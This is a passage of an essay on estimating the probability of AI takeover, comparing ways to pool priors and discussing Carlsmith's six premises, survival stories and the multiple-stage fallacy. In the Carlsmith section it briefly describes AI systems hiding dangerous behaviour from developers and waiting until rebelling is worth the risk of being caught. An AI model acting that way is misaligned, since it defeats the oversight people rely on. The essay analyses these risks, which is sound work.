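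If each comparison has a 50% chance of being the right one, the combined estimate is 5%. If the comparison with a rival species has only a 1 in 20 chance, the combined estimate is 0.5%. Someone who averages the two numbers without thinking about weights has in effect given the rival-species comparison a 50% chance of being right.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, objects that this method can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In its example, three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. Nothing distinguishes the outcomes, so each should get a third, which is what the arithmetic mean gives. The geometric mean gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. A forecaster could scale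 the figures up to 100%, but then the probability of one outcome would depend on whether anybody had asked about the others.

The geometric mean makes more sense when several people have each considered the whole question and an extreme answer may reflect real knowledge. A critic commenting under the essay imagines asking ten people about the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, whereas the geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million.

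The reply is a case where the outlier is right. Ten people estimate their chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine judge from the sequence's length and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looked the sequence up, found it in every known variant of the Covid virus, and says 1 in 10. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the forecaster needs to know where they came from. Pooled odds have tended to score better than averaged probabilities on questions that resolve quickly, but that record is of little help with something as unusual as AI takeover.

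The geometric mean is also consistent with Bayes' rule. If everyone agrees on a likelihood ratio, the forecaster gets the same answer by pooling the priors and then updating as by updating each prior and then pooling. The arithmetic mean also gives the same answer in either order, provided the forecaster updates the weights on the views as well as the priors. Suppose some evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the forecaster gives equal weight to the machine view, with a prior of 0.001%, and the rival-species view, with a prior of 10%. Averaging the priors first gives 5%, which the evidence raises to about 34%. Updating first gives 0.01% and 53%, which average only 26% if the weights stay equal. But the evidence was nearly twice as probable on the rival-species view as on the machine view, so it should also raise the weight on the rival-species view from 50% to about 66%. With the new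 weights, the average is 34% again.

Sometimes neither average is right. Suppose two experts both start at 10%, find separate evidence, and both move to 25%. Each has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, so someone who trusts them both should multiply the original odds by 9 and arrive at 50%.

Priors from different reference classes mostly rest on conflicting assumptions about what AI is, so the arithmetic mean is usually the better way to combine them. A forecaster who uses it should focus mostly on the highest prior and its weight, because those two numbers largely determine the result.

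### What pooling does to Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff calculated an arithmetic mean of 3.75% for the probability of extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI. His geometric mean is about 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
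| Threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| All classes | 3.75% | 0.03% |

His estimates for inventions run only from 0.6% to 6.3%, so the different averages are close together. His estimates for product defects run from about two in ten billion to 58.5%, so the choice of average matters much more.

He starts with equal weights, then gives less weight to estimates that largely repeat one another. He also occasionally departs from equal weights when the case for one class seems strong enough. The two classes with the most weight, new species and other extinction threats, have averages that differ by a factor of more than a thousand, which explains much of the gap between his overall figures.

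Zeros have to be replaced because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next-lowest value and each 100% with the next-highest. That is reasonable, but the replacement is arbitrary and can change the result a lot. If the priors are 10%, 0.1% and 0, his method turns the zero into 0.1%, and the geometric mean is about 0.5%. If he used one in a million instead, it would be about 0.05%. The arithmetic mean is about 3.4% either way.

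His range of 16% to 26% for AI control of resources within fifty years probably contains a mistake. The lower figure is an arithmetic mean and the higher one a geometric mean. But his geometric mean is only 0.8% for the first ten years and 3.3% for AI's eventual share, and it makes little sense for AI to control far more within fifty years than it eventually will. Weights that roughly reproduce his other averages give a fifty-year geometric mean of about 2.5%, so the published 25.8% may be 2.58% with the decimal point in the wrong place. That would make his range about 3% to 16%. His estimate for control is still well above his estimate for extinction with either average.

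### Stating a distribution instead of an average

A single average hides how widely the possibilities are spread, and Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that the spread matters more than the average. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument. The average answers for each step ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI.

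Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Each result stood for a world we might be living in. About half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%.

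So many worlds came out safe because one low answer pulls down the whole product and a high answer can't make up for it. Six steps at 60% each multiply to about 5%. If one of them falls to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% only brings it to 1.3%.

Bates concludes that people should make separate plans for a low-risk world and a high-risk one, and spend more on finding out which they live in. In a high-risk world, it might be worth giving up much of AI's economic benefit. In a low-risk world, governments could treat AI roughly as they treat natural pandemics, with light precautions and a huge response if something goes wrong. The most useful step in the survey to investigate was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over.

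But for a bet, or a decision that can't wait, the probability to use is the ordinary average of the simulations, which was a little under 10%, rather than 1.6%. Worlds with a risk of at least 50% make up 5% of the total, so they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to that average.

Suppose a precaution would remove a risk entirely and is worth taking if the risk is above 3%. A forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 19.8%. If they have to decide now, they should take the precaution, because it removes 10 percentage points of risk on average. They would wrongly turn it down if they relied on the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a risk of about 2.2%. If they can find out the true risk first, they can use the distribution to see that finding out is worth some effort.

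The method also fails if the steps are connected, as Bates acknowledges. Suppose half the people in a survey answer 90% to two questions and the other half answer 10% to both, because they disagree about something that affects both answers. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% or 1%. Mixing different people's answers at random also gives 9% half the time, so three-quarters of the simulated worlds have a risk below 10%, although only half the people believe the risk is that low. Someone who thinks AI systems will be hard to align may well also think they will be hard to contain, so the survey's share of safe worlds could be too high.

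### The case for giving no number

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson from the spread of estimates, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a probability can be justified to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI. They say induction fails because there is no suitable reference class.

Deduction needs a reliable theory. We have one for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how an impact's size relates to its frequency. They can therefore estimate how often much larger ones will happen, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would ruin harvests everywhere. For AI, some researchers have assumed that a machine as capable as a human would need about as much computation as a brain. Even if that assumption is right, it might let us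 predict when such a machine will exist, but not whether people would lose control of it.

That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly stories about what AI might do, without quantitative models.

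A good track record doesn't solve this problem, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters for overestimating very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

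They object to governments using extinction forecasts to restrict what people do, because a government owes the public a justification that reasonable people couldn't simply reject. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

The physicist David Deutsch makes a broader objection, building on the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, since anyone who could predict a future discovery in detail would already have made it. Deutsch concludes that events that depend on future knowledge have no knowable probability. In Russian roulette we know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, but we can't even list the possible outcomes for civilisation, because they depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. On this view, putting a percentage on AI takeover is prophecy, and people should instead criticise explanations of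 how it might happen and try to solve the problems they find.

This objection seems too strong if it applies to every event that depends on new ideas. Elections depend on ideas that campaigners haven't had yet, but forecasters can still predict them better than chance. Deutsch's defenders could answer that few important new ideas arrive in the weeks before an election, whereas a century could bring many. That is a good reason to be much less sure about AI in 2100 than about next month's election. The same reasoning applies equally to people who are confident that AI will never take over, since their forecast also depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

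### Why people still need probabilities

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI whether or not anyone has a good estimate. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) points out that risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities based on expert judgement. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told investigators that they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA had to decide whether to launch without large trials to settle the disagreement.

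People who refuse to put a number on the chance of takeover still have to judge it when they make decisions that depend on it. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a takeover that people would pay $10 trillion to avoid. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of takeover is above 1 in 5,000. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance is lower than that, and nobody can challenge this assumption unless the official states it. The official might instead reject the rule for a reason unrelated to the size of the risk, such as distrust of the people who would enforce it.

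Price thinks the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. An obvious objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything if someone invented a big enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a weak reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that those claims have any sound basis.

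Price and his opponents disagree mainly about who has to prove their case. Courts require strong proof before convicting anyone because a false conviction is so harmful, whereas emergency rooms accept many false alarms because a missed heart attack can be fatal. Narayanan and Kapoor want something closer to the court's standard of proof before AI is restricted, while Price responds to warnings about AI more as an emergency room responds to chest pain. Better estimates alone wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the two sides also disagree about how harmful unnecessary restrictions would be.

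A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises another difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, but if nobody can estimate the danger reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase it. They want governments to choose policies that fit "a range of possible estimates" and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asks whether those policies should also do some good if the risk is high. It seems they should, which suggests testing policies against both low and high estimates as an alternative to giving a single number or none.

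### Giving a range

Philosophers use the term "imprecise probability" for an opinion that is a range instead of a single number. *Average probabilities, not log odds* finds such a range by asking which bets a person would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some claim is true. Someone who would buy the ticket for 1 cent or less and sell it for 10 cents or more, but wouldn't trade at prices in between, has a range of 1% to 10%. They may have good reason to leave a gap between their buying and selling prices, since a stranger keen to take the other side of a bet may know something they don't.

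A range of probabilities is enough for a decision when every probability in it supports the same choice. A forecaster might give a range of 0.001% to 10% for AI takeover.

- If requiring companies to report serious incidents is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.0001%, the forecaster should support it.
- If a permanent worldwide ban is worth its cost only when the risk is above 20%, the forecaster should oppose it.
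- If a two-year delay is worth its cost when the risk is above 1%, the range doesn't settle the question.

To decide on the delay, the forecaster needs more than the range. They could look for evidence that narrows it, or adopt a rule for cases like this. A cautious rule would use the top of the range and support the delay, while a rule that puts the burden of proof on those proposing restrictions would use the bottom and oppose it. The forecaster could also take a weighted arithmetic mean of the possibilities, but then they would be relying on a single number again.

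Evidence with the same likelihood ratio at both ends of a range shifts the range without narrowing it. To narrow the range, the forecaster needs evidence about which reference class is right, such as whether AI systems pursue their own aims without being asked to.

Using a range instead of a single probability can also lead someone to pass up a guaranteed profit. Someone with a range of 1% to 10% might refuse to pay 5 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, because at 1% the ticket is worth only 1 cent. They might also refuse to pay 94 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is false, because at 10% that ticket is worth only 90 cents. Together the tickets cost 99 cents and are certain to pay $1. The person can avoid this by considering related choices together, but that is much harder for a government making hundreds of decisions over many years.

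### Signs of false precision

An estimate is falsely precise if it includes digits that a reasonable change of method would alter. The arithmetic mean of 0.001% and 10% is 5.0005%, but if the forecaster could reasonably give the higher prior any weight from a quarter to three-quarters, the answer could be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%, so "a few per cent" is about as precise as they can be. Freitas-Groff's 3.75% is a useful record of a calculation, but its last two digits mean very little when another defensible average is a hundred times lower.

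An average that lies outside the range of its inputs is also a bad sign. Freitas-Groff's average estimate is that AI will run 30.5% of the economy within fifty years, but the lowest estimate in that class is 34.3%. He warns that the work is rough and invites readers to change the weights, which is much better than presenting such numbers as final. A figure given without its weights, its time period or a definition of the outcome deserves more suspicion.

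People can also state their beliefs too precisely. If someone says 7% but can't think of anything that would move them to 5% or 10%, they are probably expressing a general level of worry. Others may interpret the same number in quite different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. This baffled experts, many of whom would consider 15% an emergency.

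## Moving from the prior to a probability of AI takeover

To get from a prior, or a range of priors, to an estimate of AI takeover, a forecaster first has to convert any prior about extinction into one about takeover. They then have to update on the evidence about AI, most of which the prior leaves out, and compare the result with an estimate built from the separate steps of a takeover. They also have to allow for the chance that the reasoning behind those steps is wrong.

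### From extinction to takeover

If AI could cause extinction only by first taking over, a simple formula connects the two probabilities:

P(AI-caused extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover)

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AI-caused extinction at 0.4% and thinks a takeover would end in extinction one time in five. Dividing 0.4% by 0.2 gives a 2% probability of takeover. The probability would be 0.8% if extinction followed half the time, and 8% if it followed one time in twenty.

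Nobody has measured how often extinction would follow, so forecasters have to estimate it. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, points out that even the worst pandemic might miss a remote island or an isolated tribe in the Amazon. It suggests that participants gave AI the highest risk of literal extinction because AI might deliberately hunt down survivors.

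But an AI system that could hunt people down might have no reason to. Carlsmith notes that a system could gain most of its power peacefully, for example by selling valuable goods and services. Developers might also remove a system's tendency to harm people directly but not its tendency to seek power. A system might still kill people who threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. It would have advantages in a war, since germs wouldn't hurt it and it could keep backup copies of itself.

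For these reasons, someone can be confident that AI won't cause extinction without being confident that it won't take over. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) separate the two questions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask whether AI will become better than people at every economically valuable task, whether it will then take over, and whether its aims will be bad for people, either from the start or because they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. They chose inputs that roughly reproduce well-known estimates of doom. Multiplying these inputs in stages gives the probability of takeover that each estimate implies.

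| Illustration | AI arrives | It takes over if it arrives | Takeover | Doom after takeover | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds on every question | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 19% |
| AI is certain but often controllable | 100% | 30% | 30% | 65% | 20% |
| AI is certain and hard to control, but probably well aligned | 100% | 80% | 80% | 19% | 15% |
| Little changes | 20% | 10% | 2% | 19% | 0.38% |

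The top three rows have similar probabilities of doom, but their takeover probabilities range from 25% to 80%. The bottom row reproduces the superforecasters' 0.38% with a takeover probability of 2%, close to the example above. Growiec and Prettner warn that the inputs are only illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to the forecasters. They also define "takeover" more broadly than usual, to include cases in which people willingly hand decisions to AI and benefit from it, and their "doom" includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The table therefore shows how far apart the two probabilities can be, but it isn't evidence about their true values.

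Two people can also give the same extinction estimate for opposite reasons. One might put takeover at 0.5% and give it an 80% chance of killing everyone. Another might put takeover at 20% and give it only a 2% chance of killing everyone. Both estimates of extinction come to 0.4%, and dividing that by one in five would give a takeover estimate of 2%, which is wrong for both people.

The forecaster should also subtract any extinction risk that doesn't involve takeover. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne name rogue AI and misuse by terrorists as two of the most salient routes to disaster. If a quarter of the 0.4% came from terrorists using AI to design a disease, only 0.3% would come from takeover, and the implied takeover probability would fall from 2% to 1.5%.

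### Updating on the evidence about AI

Once the forecaster has a prior for takeover, they convert it to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The three priors below come from the earlier counts of inventions. The lowest compares AI with 1,000 ordinary inventions and starts from Beta(0.01, 1), which assumes that inventions almost never end the world. The other two start from the Jeffreys prior and compare AI with 100 and 10 threatening inventions. None of the inventions ended the world or took control of it, so the counts used to estimate the chance of destruction can also supply rough priors for takeover.

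| Prior for takeover | After evidence with a ratio of 10 | After evidence with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% (1 in 200) | 4.8% | 33% |
| 4.5% (1 in 22) | 32% | 83% |

In this table, the prior matters more than the evidence. Making the evidence ten times stronger raises each estimate at most tenfold, whereas moving from the lowest prior to the highest raises it hundreds or thousands of times. A forecaster who starts at 0.001% and updates on evidence with a ratio of 100 ends up at 0.1%, still far below the other two priors.

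A likelihood ratio of 100 is also hard to reach. Two pieces of evidence with ratios of 10 multiply to 100 only if they are independent, meaning that knowing about one wouldn't make the other easier to predict. Two essays that make the same argument aren't independent, and neither are two experts who learned it from the same teacher. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. If nine in ten of them would be worried whether or not the danger was real, their worry has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

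The evidence also has to be new, or the forecaster will count it twice. Suppose they base their prior on the comparison with rival species. They estimate a 1 in 8 chance that AI will affect us as humans affected other large animals, and a 50% chance of takeover if it does, so their prior is 6.25%. An essay on what happened to gorillas shouldn't change that number, because the prior already includes that comparison.

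The forecaster might still raise the 1 in 8 if AI systems started doing original science and engineering, which humans do and gorillas don't. Evidence that is seven times as likely if AI resembles humans as it is if AI resembles gorillas would raise the 1 in 8 to 1 in 2, and the takeover estimate to 25%. The forecaster is using the new facts to decide how well the comparison fits, so this isn't double counting.

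The same mistake is easy to make with a prior based on threatening inventions. AI, like the other inventions, is in that class because somebody could tell a plausible story about how it might end the world, so the existence of that story can't also raise the estimate. The estimate should rise only to the extent that the case about AI is stronger than the cases about the other inventions.

### Carlsmith's six premises

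Another approach is to set the prior aside, describe one way a takeover might happen, and estimate the probability of each step. Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the period up to 2070. His argument is about AI systems that make plans, understand what they could achieve with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true.

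| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build these systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
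| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth premise is close to the usual meaning of takeover, so his figure for takeover by this route was about 5.4%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate for catastrophe had risen above 10%.

He was least sure how to think about the third premise. Developers will look for dangerous behaviour before they release a system, and to hide it, the system would have to care about being released and avoid detection. But competition could push careless developers to release systems they don't understand, and a system might hold back until rebelling was worth the risk of being caught. On the fifth premise, he thought a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would probably provoke a response. Countries cut back on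 nuclear power after a few accidents, for instance, and have largely avoided human cloning. But he thought a world that had let things get that bad would be in serious trouble.

Carlsmith treats 5% as a rough estimate. When he tried high and low values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also suspected that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

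His reviewers' estimates varied much more. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he worked, asked people to review the report and published the probabilities of twelve reviewers, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of a little under 3%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest. He put the chance that the systems would be possible by 2070 at 75%, higher than Carlsmith did, but he gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%.

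Modest differences over a few premises can also produce large disagreements. Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for the second, third and fourth premises, but gave the first 25% instead of 65% and the fifth 20% instead of 40%. He also gave the sixth 50% instead of 95%, partly because he thought that AI systems which took over might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones. His estimate for catastrophe was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's, and his answers imply about 1% for takeover.

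A forecaster can use these premises to check an estimate that started from a prior. Suppose they updated a very low prior and reached 0.1%. To get the same answer from Carlsmith's premises, they would have to divide his result by about fifty. They could roughly halve every probability, which would lower the first premise to 34% and the third to 21%, or they could lower a single premise to less than 2%. If neither seems reasonable when they look at the premises one at a time, they should doubt the prior or this way of building an estimate.

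### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues turn the question round and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four safeguards, any one of which would be enough.

- A technical plateau, in which the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- A cultural plateau, in which humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful.
- Alignment, in which very powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying us.
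- Oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

They see a serious difficulty with each one. Large investments and steady improvement make a technical plateau look unlikely. A ban needs nearly everyone to cooperate, even though each country and company would gain by cheating. AI systems might conflict with people over resources, or because people are trying to control them. Oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems became more powerful.

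Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. To find the probability, a forecaster estimates the chance that each safeguard fails, assuming the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the four together. The result is 6.25% if each has a 50% chance of failing, and 0.01% if each has a 10% chance. The table gives several imaginary forecasters' estimates of the chance that each safeguard succeeds.

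| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ ninefold on how often each safeguard fails, but their final estimates differ 6,561-fold because the difference compounds across four safeguards. A general belief about how robust the world is could have a large effect without looking extreme at any one step. A slight optimist who gives each safeguard a 60% chance of working gets a 2.6% probability of takeover, while a slight pessimist who gives each a 40% chance gets 13%.

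Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's view is unreasonable and that the risk is probably at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have no more than an 80% chance of saving us, then alignment and oversight together need at least a 75% chance of working to keep the total below 5%. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on accepting the 80% figure. Their estimate also covers the next few thousand years, and it is much easier to believe that the science will be too hard until 2070 than for millennia.

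Forecasters need to adjust the 6.25% before comparing it with an estimate of AI takeover. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its population shrinks drastically for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. This definition excludes a future in which AI has political control but lets people live much as they like. Such a future would be a takeover if people hadn't agreed to it, so a forecaster who accepts the 6.25% should give takeover a somewhat higher probability over the same period.

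### How the framing sets a default

People often answer "about 50%" when they don't know. Giving that answer for each of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument produces a 1.6% chance of catastrophe. With the four safeguards, the same answer gives 6.25%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares sketches a third version, in which humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. At 50% for each condition, humanity has a 1 in 8 chance of surviving, so the chance of catastrophe is 87.5%.

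The same ignorance therefore leads to an estimate of 1.6%, 6.25% or 87.5%, depending on how someone divides the question. A conclusion looks unlikely when it depends on a list of things that must all happen, whichever side writes the list.

Cappelen and colleagues openly want to shift the burden of proof. People who hear a story about destruction tend to point out how speculative it is, but if asked for a story about survival, they may find that their optimism is just as speculative. This exercise is useful for someone who has never asked why they expect things to go well, but it doesn't show who should bear the burden of proof. A sceptic can reply that humanity has a long record of surviving threats, usually for reasons nobody listed in advance.

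That reply points to a difference between the two lists. Carlsmith's premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, such as somebody accidentally releasing a dangerous system that never looked attractive to use. His product is therefore a lower bound if each probability is right, and he would add a percentage point or two for what it misses. The product for the four safeguards is too high if there are other ways of surviving. Working through both lists is better than relying on either, because their omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions.

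### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thinks Carlsmith's estimate is much too low, partly because it divides the argument into six steps. Yudkowsky named this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". In a well-known example from 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage implied a chance of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

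The error comes from failing to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier steps had already happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a candidate is a brilliant campaigner who gets through each stage 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that he is a poor one who gets through each stage 10% of the time. Before the contest begins, he has a 50% chance of getting through any given stage, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. His true chance of getting through all six is

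0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 = 27%

Getting through the first stage is good evidence that the candidate is a brilliant campaigner, so his chance of getting through the second is 82%, and his chances at later stages are close to 90%. A forecaster who kept assigning 50% to each stage would underestimate his chance of getting through all of them by a factor of 17.

With AI, a general inability to deal with new dangers could play the same role as the candidate's talent. If people had already released systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, that would be evidence that they handle AI badly and are more likely to fail to stop a takeover. Soares gave a rough estimate of 77% when he divided the argument into three steps, but 69% when he divided it into six, which suggests that he was making some of the same mistake himself.

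In a reply that appears alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith says that some claims do need many things to be true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. Merging the steps would hide how unlikely the prediction is. He thinks a good argument has as many steps as the claim requires, and that any common cause should be a step of its own. He doubts some of the proposed common causes, since the technical difficulty of aligning AI seems to have little to do with how soon it arrives or how well governments respond.

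He also condensed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But this isn't much of a defence, because he tried to keep his probabilities consistent between the versions, so the second was bound to agree with the first. A better test would be to give each version to a different group of people who had seen neither.

Soares's alternative also has a weakness. Carlsmith points out that humanity might survive even if some of the three conditions on the list aren't met, for example if the technical problem turned out to be easy and 20 years of preparation weren't necessary. To show how the list works, Soares gave the conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He said these weren't his own numbers, and the true chance would be higher if humanity could survive without some of the conditions.

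The objection seems right about how people make mistakes, but it doesn't show how large the mistake is in Carlsmith's case. He was aware of the problem and gave several later premises fairly high probabilities, though he told Soares that he was considering revising the fifth to reflect a stronger link with the fourth. If he had given that premise 80% instead of 40%, his result would have doubled to about 10%. A forecaster can check for the same mistake by asking, for each premise, what they would have learned about the world if everything before it had already happened.

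### Allowing for a faulty argument

Even a carefully built estimate may rest on a mistake that affects every step. Carlsmith gives some weight to the possibility that the whole habit of thinking about AI systems as roughly rational agents is misguided. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg give a formula for including this possibility. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

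P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a forecaster thinks the six-premise argument gives a 5% chance of takeover if it is sound, and there is a 50% chance that it is. If it isn't sound, they fall back on a prior of 0.01%. Their estimate is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.01% = 2.5%

"Sound" here means that the argument is a reasonable way to estimate the risk, not that all six premises are true. The 5% already allows for the chance that some of them are false, so a forecaster who halved it because one premise might be false would be counting that doubt twice. Carlsmith also says he tried to include his general doubts about such arguments in his probabilities, so someone who uses his figures should discount them only for doubts he didn't have.

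Ord and his co-authors were mainly interested in arguments that something is safe. The formula usually raises the risk estimates from such arguments. For example, allowing a 1% chance that the curve was badly wrong raised the estimated yearly risk of extinction by war from 1 in a trillion to about 1 in 10 million. The formula usually lowers the estimates from arguments that something is dangerous. In both cases it moves the estimate towards the fallback prior, so the prior still matters after a forecaster has worked through a detailed argument.

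The formula also makes extremely low estimates hard to defend. With a fallback prior of 0.01%, a forecaster can end up below 0.1% only by giving the argument less than about a 2% chance of being sound. Few people who have read a long argument and found no clear mistake could be that sure it is unsound.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to this kind of reasoning. It denies that a smaller disaster gives an unprecedented one a probability of at least 1% or 5%, because probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. The paper also argues that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions ran into diminishing returns, and expects AI to do so long before it reaches anything like superintelligence.

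The coins are a poor example here because the one-in-a-trillion figure assumes that they are fair. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody has swapped them for two-headed ones, the chance of 40 heads is about 0.1%, a billion times higher. The essay answers such objections by saying that a pattern confirmed by evidence should stand until someone finds contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method. That would be a strong reply if people had tested the pattern on machines as capable as humans, but the past revolutions all depended on human researchers.

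The essay is right that being fallible doesn't make every disaster at least 1% likely. The forecaster also has to say how likely the disaster would be if they were wrong. Someone might see a 10% chance that their reasons for dismissing takeover are wrong, and a 0.1% chance of takeover if they are. That adds only 0.01 percentage points to their estimate. Admitting that they could be wrong doesn't by itself support a high estimate, because most ways of being wrong don't end in a takeover.

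### Whether extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence

People who give takeover a very low prior often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In Bayesian terms, raising a tiny prior to a substantial probability takes a huge likelihood ratio. A forecaster who starts at 0.001% needs a ratio of about 11,000 to reach 10%.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related argument in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). Some people who worry about AI believe we live at the most influential time there will ever be. If civilisation lasts, far more people will live after us than are alive now, and hardly any of them can live at the most influential time. MacAskill therefore gives the claim a very low prior, and he doesn't think the arguments for it are strong enough to overcome that. If there will be a million centuries and each is equally likely to be the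 most influential, the prior for ours is one in a million, and raising it to 10% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 111,000.

This prior doesn't carry over to takeover, because takeover isn't equally likely in every century. It can't happen before anyone builds capable AI, and a lasting takeover can happen only once. Suppose that each century after such AI arrives has a 10% chance of takeover if it hasn't already happened. Then the chance that takeover happens in the first of those centuries is 10%, while the chance that it happens in the hundredth is about 0.0003%. Spreading the probability evenly over all centuries would greatly underestimate the risk in the first.

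A different reply is that ordinary observation overcomes tiny priors every day. A shuffled deck can be in about 8 × 10^67 orders, so the prior for any one of them is extremely small. Yet anyone who looks through the cards becomes almost certain of their order. Suppose the person misreads the deck 1% of the time, and a misreading is equally likely to give any of the wrong orders. The chance that they report a particular order is 99% if the deck is in that order, and about 1 in 8 × 10^69 if it is not. This likelihood ratio is large enough to outweigh the prior, so the person should be 99% sure of what they saw.

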